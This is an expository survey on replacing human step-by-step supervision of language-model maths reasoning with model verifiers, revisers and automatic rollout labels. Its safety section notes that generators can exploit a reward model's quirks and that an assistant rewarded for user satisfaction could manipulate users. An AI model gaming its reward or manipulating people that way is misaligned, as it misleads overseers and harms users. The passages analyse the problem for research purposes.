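# Verifier-reviser systems as a substitute for human step-by-step supervision

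## What process supervision is and what a verifier and a reviser replace

Process supervision means training or checking an AI model with feedback on each step of its work. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. Researchers have studied the two mostly on mathematics problems, where a language model writes out a solution line by line and a computer can compare the last line with a known answer. A step is one part of the solution, such as a line of algebra or a claim in a proof. For a model that operates software, a step is one action.

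Process supervision originally depended on people who read and marked every step of a solution. This is slow and expensive, and few people can do it for advanced material. A verifier-reviser system replaces these people with models. A generator writes the first solution, and a verifier judges the solution or its steps with a score, a written criticism or both. A reviser, often the generator with a different prompt, then uses the verifier's report to rewrite the solution.

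### A worked example

A shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens. Fifteen of the pens are faulty, and the shop sells the rest for 2 dollars each. How much money does the shop take in? Here are three solutions a model might write.

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final answer | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 15 = 81 | 81 × 2 = 162 | right | none |
| Faulty | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 15 = 71 | 71 × 2 = 142 | wrong | step 2 |
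| Lucky | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 15 = 71 | 71 × 2 = 162 | right | step 2 |

Outcome supervision labels the whole faulty solution wrong, without showing whether the mistake was in the multiplication, the subtraction or the price. Process supervision marks step 1 right and step 2 wrong, which shows where the mistake is. Step 3 is harder to label because its arithmetic is correct (71 × 2 = 142) but it carries over an earlier mistake. Annotators usually either stop at the first error or count everything after it as wrong.

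The lucky solution loses ten pens at step 2 and gains twenty dollars at step 3. The two errors cancel, so the solution passes a check of its final answer. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training shifts it towards those with the highest reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the lucky solution gets the same reward as the correct one.

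### Reward models and best-of-N

Nobody can mark every solution a model will ever write, so developers train a second model to predict the marks. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer will be correct, and a process reward model scores each step. Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *GLoRe*, write the difference as two probabilities. For a question $Q$ and the steps so far $P_i = (S_1, \dots, S_i)$, the outcome model estimates

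$$p(\text{final answer correct} \mid Q, P_i)$$

and the process model estimates

$$p(S_i \text{ correct} \mid Q, P_i).$$

The training data for an outcome reward model labels all three steps of the faulty pen solution "incorrect", including the valid step 12 × 8 = 96, and all three steps of the lucky solution "correct". Over many samples, the step 12 × 8 = 96 appears in solutions with both labels, so the model's score for it approaches roughly the probability that this generator will reach the correct answer from there (the step value).

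Either kind of reward model can serve as a verifier in best-of-N, the simplest way to use one: sample N independent solutions and keep the one with the highest score. A process reward model yields one score per step, so somebody has to choose a way of combining them. A common choice is to multiply. If a model gave the correct pen solution step scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the product would be about 0.91; scores of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.90 for the lucky solution would give about 0.09, and best-of-N would keep the correct one. (These scores are invented for illustration.)

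### The two founding comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task. It used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The most outcome-based generator saw five worked examples in its prompt and then trained on those of its own solutions that had reached the right answer. The process-based generator learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each system sampled 96 solutions per problem. Some versions used a reward model to help choose among them, and the others took the most common answer.

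The team measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong answer. They also measured reasoning error, which they call trace error. This is the share of solutions with a correct answer in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

| Training of the generator | How the team chose among samples | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
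| Human solutions | most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Scores of an outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two kinds of training gave similar results on final answers but not on reasoning. For a problem about a class with 30 boys, three times as many girls and a tenth as many nongendered children, the outcome-trained generator repeatedly wrote that there were 3 boys, but still got the correct total of 123.

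The reasoning figures are noisy, though. For each model, two annotators checked each of 200 problems that it had answered correctly. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both annotators must agree that there is an error, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. The 11.4% ranges from 4.8% to 18.0% in the same way, so the ranges overlap. The annotators agreed on 87% of solutions, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.34. People seem to find it hard to agree on wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer, which matters whenever human labels are used as the standard for judging a machine.

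The last row of the table bears most on replacing people. Nobody labelled steps for that system, and its reasoning error was less than half that of the generator trained on final answers directly (5.5% against 12.4%). Uesato and colleagues traced this to the outcome reward model, whose predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. They also warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

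*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024; first circulated in 2023) returned to the question with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. The generator was based on GPT-4, and the problems came from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. They used neutral for ambiguous cases, such as a valid but unhelpful step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

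The test used best-of-N selection, with 1,860 samples for each of 500 held-out problems. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process model scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%.

Those two reward models had trained on different data, however. The outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, while the process model's training set was weighted heavily towards convincing wrong ones. A clean comparison using human labellers would have cost too much, so the team used their large process reward model to label data for smaller reward models. When the solutions were identical and only the form of supervision varied, step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of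 data. Outcome labels from the large model, which counted a solution as correct only if every step passed, also worked better than labels from checking the final answer, because that check had passed solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. So one of the founding studies of human process supervision already used a model in place of human labellers, although that model had itself learned from human labels.

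Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the DeepMind result to scale. They say that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and performs better as more labels are added. That seems plausible, but the two studies also measured different things. The OpenAI team graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so the 78.2% figure doesn't show how many of them reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The team also did not train the generator on the scores.

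More capable models still produce lucky solutions, in which unsound reasoning reaches the right answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students read solutions to 146 competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on outcome rewards. The final answer was right in 80.1% of cases, but the reasoning was sound in only 39.7%. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems rested on sound reasoning. The study applied the strict standard that a proof has to meet, so a pattern that the model found but never proved counted as a guess.

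### What the labels cost

Labelling steps required careful recruiting, even for grade-school arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate annotators, accepted 21, and then discarded the work of four who disagreed too often with the others. This left 1,560 labelled solutions and 9,856 step labels. For PRM800K, labellers had to match the researchers' judgement on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. The team collected over a million labels and kept 800,000. To get more from each label, they mainly showed people wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. They estimated that this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient, based on an experiment in which a large reward model supplied the labels instead of people.

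The labour needed to label steps depends on the material. Annotators for *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning for process reward models, earned 2 dollars per question for about ten minutes' work. Olympiad proofs take longer. Most of the annotators for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had graduate-level training in mathematics and worked with the official solutions in front of them, and each annotation went through three rounds of review. The work took over 500 hours for 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, or about 16 minutes a step. At this rate, one person working full-time would need more than a hundred years to label a dataset the size of PRM800K.

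As the work gets harder, fewer people can judge a step, and each judgement takes them longer because the errors are subtler. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for automating the labelling of proofs. Outcome supervision does not solve the problem for proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. The paper's experts scored whole proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 rather than labelling steps, and an automatic procedure took over the scoring in the last two rounds of training.

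### The loop and what it substitutes

A verifier-reviser system generates a solution, then verifies and revises it in a loop. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) describes a simple version in which the verifier finds the first doubtful step, the reviser keeps what comes before it and rewrites the rest, and the cycle ends when every step passes. In the faulty pen solution, the verifier should flag 96 − 15 = 71. The reviser then keeps 96, writes 81 and 162, and the second check finds no errors. Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics, also has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

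The lucky solution is a harder test of the loop. A verifier that has only learned to predict right answers may well pass it, a false acceptance, and the reviser would then never run. A verifier that checks steps would flag step 2, but the revised solution would still end at 162, so a benchmark that counts right answers would show no improvement. The verifier can also make the opposite mistake, a false alarm. If it flags 12 × 8 = 96, the reviser may replace a correct step with a wrong one.

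A loop of this kind can take over three separate jobs from people:

- Supplying the labels. Somebody or something has to decide which steps in the training data are right. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the choice between human and automatic labels as a trade between fidelity and scale. Havrilla and colleagues sample completions from each step and check whether any reaches the known answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) sets out to do without human labels and known answers alike.
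- Judging at the time of use. When a new solution appears, the verifier reads it and no person does. This was already so in the two founding studies, where people labelled training data and a reward model chose among the samples.
- Making the correction. A label marks a step as wrong but does not repair it. The reviser supplies the repair.

Even when human annotators were available, they rarely corrected steps. Uesato and colleagues first asked annotators to rewrite each mistaken step correctly but gave up, partly because they could not explain the task precisely enough and had no easy way to measure agreement between corrections. Early in the collection of PRM800K, labellers could write their own step when all the model's candidates were bad. Solutions then often got stuck, either in reasonable approaches that led nowhere or in errors that needed constant human attention, and the team dropped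 the option. These studies therefore provide a human standard for a verifier to match, with known rates of disagreement, but no comparable dataset of human corrections for a reviser.

A verifier and a reviser can be used at run time or in training. At run time they improve a single answer, by choosing among samples or revising one, without changing the generator. Training changes the generator, using the verifier's scores as the reward or the revised solutions as examples to imitate. Shao and colleagues use one verifier for both. The two uses place different demands on the verifier, because passing a flawed solution at run time spoils one answer, while in training it rewards the generator for a flaw it may learn to repeat.

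### Three meanings of "approximation"

When researchers say that an automatic system approximates process supervision, they can mean that the verifier's marks match those people would give, that the resulting system performs as well as one built on human labels, or that it keeps the safety properties that made some people want process supervision. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) is concerned with the first when it calls getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation the central challenge for process reward models.

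A system can match the performance of human step-by-step supervision even when its marks on individual steps differ from human marks. DeepMind's outcome-trained and process-trained generators differed by about one percentage point on final answers and eight on reasoning errors. Best-of-N results can also hide faulty reasoning when the final answer decides the grade, because a verifier isn't penalized for preferring a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning to one that reasons correctly. Even a verifier that agrees with human marks may not improve performance once training starts. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a generator trained directly on a process reward model's scores can exploit quirks of the scorer without reasoning any better. The scorer may have agreed well with people on ordinary solutions, but training pushes the generator towards unusual ones.

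Safety is the hardest of the three to measure. Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that humans endorse, instead of treating good outcomes as a sign of good behaviour. If the step labels come from final answers, no human has endorsed the steps, however accurate the verifier is. Mathematics also makes the substitute look better than it is, as Uesato and colleagues point out, because a wrong step usually ruins the answer, so process and outcome feedback mostly agree. But an assistant rewarded for users' reported satisfaction could increase its reward by manipulating them, in which case a bad step would improve the outcome.

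## Labelling steps without human annotators

The most common replacement for a human step label is a count of successful rollouts. In a rollout, a model continues a partial solution from the step in question, and a program checks whether it reaches the known answer. If many rollouts succeed, the step gets a good label. Developers of game-playing programs had long estimated the value of a position in a similar way, by playing it out many times. The count estimates the step value, which is the model's chance of reaching the known answer from that step. Most of the problems with automatic labels arise because this value can be high for a wrong step or low for a correct one.

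### The rollout procedure

*MATH-SHEPHERD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the version of automatic step labelling that most later work follows. It needs a problem, its known answer $a^*$, a solution with steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and a model, called the completer, that writes the completions.

1. Cut the solution after step $i$, leaving the problem and the steps $s_1, \dots, s_i$.
2. Sample $K$ completions from there, each ending in a final answer $a_j$.
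3. Compare every $a_j$ with $a^*$.
4. Turn the matches into a label for step $i$, then move on to the next step.

There are two usual ways to do the last part. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer:

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer and 0 if none does.

Here is the faulty pen solution with $K = 8$. (The counts are invented for illustration.)

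| Steps kept | Completions that reach 162 | Soft label | Hard label | Is the last step right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | yes |
| 12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 15 = 71 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | no |

After step 1, one completion makes a new error. Step 2 wrongly computes 96 − 15 as 71. Seven completions from there use the 71 and end at 142, while the eighth recomputes the difference as 81, without mentioning the correction, and reaches the correct answer of 162. Because the hard label requires only one successful completion, step 2 is labelled correct despite its error.

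The soft label separates the two steps well, but it is an estimate from eight samples. Its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, about 0.12 in both rows, and halving it takes four times as many completions. The hard label also depends partly on chance. If the completer's true success rate after step 2 is 1 in 8, all eight completions will fail about a third of the time, and the same wrong step will get a label of 0.

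If a weaker model writes the completions and only 3 of 8 succeed after the correct step 1, the soft label falls to 0.375. A developer who converts soft labels into yes or no with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag 12 × 8 = 96 as an error, even though only the completer has changed.

### Step value and correctness

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. For the steps so far, $P_i$:

- $V_\pi(P_i)$ is the probability that the current model $\pi$ reaches the right answer from $P_i$.
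- $V^*(P_i)$ is the probability that an ideal solver does, meaning one that makes no mistakes of its own and builds on the steps as written.
- $C(P_i)$ is 1 if every step in $P_i$ is logically correct, and 0 otherwise.

Rollouts estimate $V_\pi$, while human annotators try to mark $C$. The ideal solver must build on what is written, because a perfect solver who was free to start again would succeed after any steps, even nonsense, and its success rate would carry no information about them.

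If we treat the success rates above as the true ones, the pen problem gives these values:

| Steps so far | $V_\pi$ | $V^*$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96, stronger completer | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| 96, weaker completer | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |
| 96, then 71 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 96, then 71, then 162 (the lucky solution) | about 1 | 1 | 0 |

After a correct step, $V^*$ and $C$ are both 1, and $V_\pi$ is 1 only if the model reliably reaches the correct answer from there. After a wrong step, $C$ is 0, and $V^*$ is also 0 if the error changes the final answer. $V_\pi$ is then 0 if the model never repairs the error or cancels it with another one. All three agree when these conditions hold at every step, and grade-school arithmetic comes fairly close to meeting them.

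The last row of the table is the hard case because the lucky solution has already reached 162 by step 3. A completion only has to repeat that answer, so the step passes under both kinds of label even though it contains the false statement 71 × 2 = 162. A better completer can close the gap between $V_\pi$ and $V^*$ but not the gap between $V^*$ and $C$, because comparing final answers can't reveal an error that leaves the final answer right.

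Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of the Qwen team at Alibaba, make the same distinction in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They use "process reward model" for a model that judges whether the current step is correct, and "value model" for one that predicts future success. Training on rollout labels produces something closer to a value model, even if its developers call it a process reward model.

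Sampling more completions makes soft labels more precise but can make hard labels worse. Suppose a completer still reaches the correct answer from a faulty step 5% of the time. The chance that at least one completion succeeds, making the hard label wrong, is $1 - 0.95^K$, which is 19% for 4 completions, 34% for 8 and 81% for 32. Math-Shepherd found this pattern when it compared labels with its team's own marks on 160 steps from GSM8K. Hard labels were 86% accurate with 4 completions and became less accurate with more, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human marks. Too few completions cause the opposite error on difficult problems. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a sound step, all eight completions will fail about two times in three, and the hard label will wrongly mark the step as faulty.

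A stronger completer reaches the right answer more often from sound steps, which makes the labels more accurate, but also from faulty ones, which makes them less accurate. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested seven completers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family against the human labels in PRM800K. The hard labels matched the human ones on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Agreement was 63.1% for a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, slightly lower than the 65.5% for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

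These figures are much lower than the 86% on GSM8K. The problems in PRM800K are harder, and its wrong solutions are more convincing. The 86% was also a favourable measurement because it came from a 70-billion-parameter completer, whereas a 7-billion-parameter one labelled the training data. Labels were noticeably worse when the completer had not been trained on the questions under test, so they will probably be less accurate on problems that are new to it.

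### Math-Shepherd and MiPS

Math-Shepherd showed that a verifier could learn from these labels at scale. The team used two small models to sample solutions to the GSM8K and MATH training problems, ran 8 completions from each step, and gave each step a hard label. This produced about 440,000 labelled solutions. Choosing among 256 samples with the resulting process reward model usually worked better than using an outcome reward model or taking the most common answer. With solutions from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, for example, the process reward model reached 44.5% on MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for the outcome model.

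The team then used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, with a reward after every step. These are the results for Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, when it writes one answer per problem:

| Reward during training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| none (the starting model) | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| step scores from Math-Shepherd | 84.1% | 33.0% |

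More than half of the improvement came from having any reward model. Step scores added another 2.3 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH. The table reports only final-answer accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning also improved. Before reinforcement learning, using the reward model to choose among Mistral's solutions to 500 MATH problems was more accurate than taking the most common answer (37.3% against 35.1%), but afterwards it was less accurate (41.1% against 42.3%). The team suspected that the original reward model was too weak to judge the improved generator.

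Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), a separate group at the University of California, San Diego and Google, developed nearly the same method at the same time. In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, they call it model-induced process supervision, or MiPS. They computed soft labels from 32 completions on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and from 8 on MATH. For code, they checked whether completions passed hidden tests instead of whether they matched a known answer. Their verifier improved accuracy over an outcome-trained one by 0.67 points on GSM8K, 4.16 on MATH and 0.92 on MBPP.

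The more useful part of the MiPS study is its account of how the noise should change the use of the scores. Soft labels are too low for correct steps because the completer makes mistakes, and they tend to be lowest near the start. If a model gets each remaining step right 95% of the time, a correct step with ten steps left has a value of about 0.60, while one with a single step left has a value of 0.95. A low early score may therefore only mean that many steps remain. Hard labels, by contrast, are too high.

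This affects how to combine step scores for best-of-N. With human labels, it makes sense to multiply the scores or take the lowest, because one wrong step should sink a solution. The MiPS group found that taking the highest score worked better for soft labels. In a test on GSM8K with a Mistral-based verifier, soft labels gave 80.3% with the highest score and 77.8% with the lowest, while hard labels gave 78.1% with the highest and 79.2% with the lowest. Judging a solution by its best step makes sense only because these scores are forecasts. Zhang and colleagues later recommended using only the last step's score, since a forecast made at the end already takes in everything before it. A verifier used this way does the job of an outcome reward model, and they acknowledge that the approach departs from the purpose of a process reward model.

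### Reducing the cost

Labelling every step takes $K$ completions per step, so a ten-step solution at $K = 8$ needs 80. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) identify this heavy computation and the noise as the two main problems with rollout labels. Several methods avoid most of the computation, but each has its own requirements.

**Binary search.** OmegaPRM, which Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google described in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), looks only for the first error. For a ten-step solution with a wrong final answer, the system samples 8 completions after step 5. If any of them succeeds, it treats steps 1 to 5 as sound and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. Four rounds are enough to find the step among ten, so the search needs about 32 completions instead of 80. The saving depends on completions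 no longer succeeding once the solution includes the first error. In the pen example, a search that cut the solution after step 2 would find one success in eight and put the error at step 3.

**Changes in confidence.** Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, do without completions. They train an outcome reward model $f$ in the ordinary way, have it score the solution after every step, and look for sudden drops:

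$$\Delta_t = \frac{f(P_{t+1}) - f(P_t)}{f(P_t)}$$

If adding a step cuts confidence by half or more ($\Delta_t \le -0.5$), the method marks an error there and counts every later step as wrong. If confidence in the faulty pen solution went from 0.875 to 0.125, the change would be −0.86, which is past the threshold. A relative measure also helps with the weak-model problem, because a correct step that leaves confidence at 0.375 isn't flagged just because that confidence is low.

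Labelling a GSM8K solution this way took 127 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), compared with 2,808 for rollouts. On MATH it took 273, compared with 21,626. The outcome model needs known answers for training but can then label problems without them. Adding 7,000 such problems raised the accuracy of best-of-5 selection from 76.0% to 78.2% for one generator. Lu and colleagues tested the labels directly only on equations whose two sides don't match, where the method had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.90 at this threshold. A calculator can also find those errors. The test doesn't cover a correct calculation of the wrong thing, such as adding the faulty pens when one should subtract them.

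**Log-probability ratios.** Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step scores from an outcome reward model of a particular form. They start with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and train a copy of it, $\pi_\theta$, on whole solutions marked right or wrong. The reward for a solution is a constant $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give it. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its parts, so the total splits into one reward per step:

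$$r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid Q, P_{i-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid Q, P_{i-1})}$$

Suppose the reference model gives the incorrect step 96 − 15 = 71 a probability of 0.05 and the trained copy gives it 0.01. The log of the ratio is about −1.6, so the step gets a negative reward. This requires no step labels or completions. But training only constrains the total reward for each solution, so the negative reward may fall on a step that didn't cause the error.

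Zhang and colleagues tested two published reward models of this type, EurusPRM-Stage1 and Stage2, on ProcessBench, a benchmark that asks a model to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones. The two models scored 31.2 and 31.3, against 56.5 for a model of the same size trained on PRM800K. Using them to select the best of eight solutions was also less accurate than choosing the most common answer (61.6% and 62.0% against 66.2%). These results come from two models with their own training data, so they are only weak evidence against the method itself.

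Many training sets include a worked solution for each problem as well as the answer, but rollouts don't use it. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, AAAI 2026) gives a language model both the worked solution and the attempt. In a single pass, the model matches each step of the attempt with the relevant steps of the worked solution, explains its judgement and labels the step. One step may match several in the worked solution, for example when it combines two calculations.

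On small hand-labelled samples (30 GSM8K examples and 56 from MATH), reference-guided labels were about as accurate as rollouts, at 87.5% against 87.3% on GSM8K and 76.2% against 76.4% on MATH, and used 2.3 times fewer tokens. On steps that match a single reference step, rollouts caught more of the wrong ones (85% against 70%) but accepted fewer of the correct ones (67% against 84%). The completer was a fairly weak model with 8 billion parameters, so $V_\pi$ probably fell well short of $V^*$, which would explain why rollouts rejected a third of the correct steps.

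The table compares what each method needs and costs for a ten-step solution, with 8 completions wherever a method samples them.

| Method | What it needs | Cost of labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts at every step (Math-Shepherd, MiPS) | known answer, completer | 80 completions |
| Binary search (OmegaPRM) | known answer, completer | about 32 completions |
| Changes in confidence (AutoPSV) | outcome reward model, trained on known answers | one reading of the solution |
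| Log-probability ratios (Yuan and colleagues) | whole solutions marked right or wrong, for training | one reading by each of two models |
| Reference solutions (SPARE) | full worked solution, capable language model | one written evaluation |

All but the last of these methods derive their labels from final answers, so solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are a problem for each of them. In the last method, a model compares the steps with a worked solution, so it has at least a chance of noticing an error like 71 × 2 = 162.

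### Rollout labels, model judges and human labels

Inaccurate labels can still be good enough to train on, so the more practical test is to train verifiers on different labels and compare the results. The Math-Shepherd team did this in 2023 and reported that a verifier trained on their automatic labels was better at choosing among solutions to MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K. They attributed this to their dataset being four times as large and to PRM800K's solutions coming from a GPT-4 model, which made them different from the ones their verifier had to judge.

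Zhang and colleagues came to a different conclusion in 2025. Disappointed with a large rollout dataset they had built for their own reward models, they compared verifiers trained on three sources of labels. Two were trained on the same 860,000 solutions, one with labels from rollouts and the other with labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that judged each step directly. The third was trained on about 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K.

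| Source of labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1, average | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH (olympiad level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model judge | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

On best-of-8, the three score within a point of each other, with rollouts first and human labels last. All three fall below the 66.2% from taking the most common answer. At finding errors, the order is reversed and the differences are large. Human labels did best with less than a third of the data, even though they covered only MATH problems and the test included harder ones.

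The two right-hand columns fit the account of step value above. On grade-school problems, the completer nearly always succeeds from a sound step, so $V_\pi$ is close to $C$, and rollouts give the best labels of the three. On olympiad problems, the completer often fails from sound steps, and rollouts give the worst labels. Only rollouts and the model judge can be compared directly, because the human labels are for different solutions.

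A verifier does well on best-of-8 by predicting right answers, which is what rollout labels train it to do. Zhang and colleagues tested whether verifiers also catch wrong steps, using the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, as the lucky pen solution does. They trained two verifiers from the same starting model. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels caught an average of 3.8% of these solutions across four problem sets, and the one trained on PRM800K caught 38.2%. One of the sets has only seven such solutions, but the gap is also wide on the other three. This is probably the most damaging result about rollout labels for a system meant to replace people who check reasoning.

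Consensus filtering labels every solution using both rollouts and a model judge, and keeps the solution in the training set only if the two agree on where the first error is. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A verifier trained on those samples found errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Agreement helps because the two labellers have different weaknesses. A judge can catch the error in 96 − 15 = 71 even if a completion recovers from it, and rollouts can show that an unfamiliar step works when the judge marks it wrong. If each labeller is right about 76% of steps and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 64% of steps, and 91% of those shared labels will be right. Real mistakes are not fully independent, so the gain is smaller. A filter also can't remove an error that both labellers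 miss, and it probably discards a larger share of the difficult solutions, where the labellers are most likely to disagree.

For their final models, Zhang and colleagues filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the verifier trained on human labels and 61.2 for the much larger judge that had helped to label the data. It caught 53.9% of the solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, so it still missed nearly half. These results show that automatic labels can produce a better verifier than the largest public set of human labels, at least with nearly six times as many samples and a strong judge. That doesn't mean each automatic label is better than a human one.

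### Working with noisy labels

Filtering throws away half the data or more, and other work tries to get more out of labels that are partly wrong. One simple option is a stricter threshold, so that a single success in eight no longer counts as a pass. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which deals with problems that include images, gives a reason to want this. Steps that pass on very few successes are mostly wrong steps that a completion happened to recover from, and training on them as correct does harm. The paper models the noise as random flips. If a fraction $\eta$ of labels are flipped and $q$ is the true probability that a step deserves a pass, the expected squared size of a training update at the best-fitting model is proportional to

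$$q(1-q)(1-4\eta) + \eta.$$

As $\eta$ rises, the part of the expected update size that depends on the step shrinks and the constant part grows. When one label in four is wrong, the step-dependent part vanishes, and updates have the same expected size for every step. Rollout labels on competition problems are wrong about that often, although their errors are not random flips.

Yet when Zhang and colleagues tried every threshold from 1/8 to 7/8 on their 3 million samples, results got worse as the threshold rose, and the any-success rule worked best. The two findings are compatible because a higher threshold removes wrong steps that got through by luck but also flags sound steps on difficult problems. The second effect seems to have been larger in the Qwen data. Hard labels also clearly beat soft ones there, but only after filtering, because the unfiltered data was too noisy to tell them apart.

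Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, adjust the threshold to the problem. They divide the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare question, and choose a cut-off by comparing this ratio with human labels. If the weaker model solves the pen problem 3 times in 8 both from the start and after step 1, the ratio is 1 and the sound step passes. If the stronger model's success rate falls from 7 in 8 at the start to 1 in 8 after the faulty step 2, the ratio is 0.14 and the step fails. This one rule handles both a weak completer and an occasional recovery. The lucky solution still passes at step 3, where its ratio is above 1.

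Xie and colleagues use a small language model as a judge to filter out the recoveries. It checks whether each successful completion succeeded by explicitly correcting the step being tested. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. This raised agreement with the human labels in PRM800K for all seven completers, to between 66.7% and 71.0% depending on the completer and the judge. In the pen example, the filter would reduce the successes from 1 in 8 to none if the judge detected the recovery. An explicit correction such as "wait, 96 − 15 is 81" is easy to detect, but recoveries are harder to catch when the completion uses 81 without comment.

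Some sound steps are still labelled as errors because the completer happened to fail from them. Reading the completions doesn't help identify these steps, since a later failure is no evidence about an earlier step. So Xie and colleagues train a verifier on the filtered labels and then use it to correct them. Wherever its score differs from the label by more than a set margin, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. They do this three times, with margins of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. From the same 128,000 solutions, ProcessBench F1 went from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 with filtered ones and 57.4 after the repeated corrections. Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, about the same as the 75.8% from choosing the most common answer.

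Two of the paper's examples show the kinds of mistake involved. In one, a solution to a factoring problem treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The verifier trained on plain rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final verifier gave it 35.8. In the other, a solution correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23 in base 10. The verifier trained on plain rollout labels gave that step 40.3, and the final verifier gave it 89.1.

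Letting a verifier overrule its own training labels works if the wrong labels are scattered, because the verifier learns the general pattern and the exceptions stand out. If the completer makes the same kind of mistake everywhere, the verifier will learn that mistake as the pattern and may overwrite the correct labels that contradict it. Xie and colleagues experimented with verifiers of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and did not train a generator on the scores.

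## Training a verifier that writes out its criticism

Most of the verifiers discussed so far return a number for each step. Given the faulty pen solution, such a verifier might score step 2 at 0.10. That score shows where the reviser should start rewriting but not what went wrong, so the reviser may make the same mistake again. A verifier that writes out its criticism could report that 96 − 15 is 81, not 71, and that step 3 uses the wrong figure.

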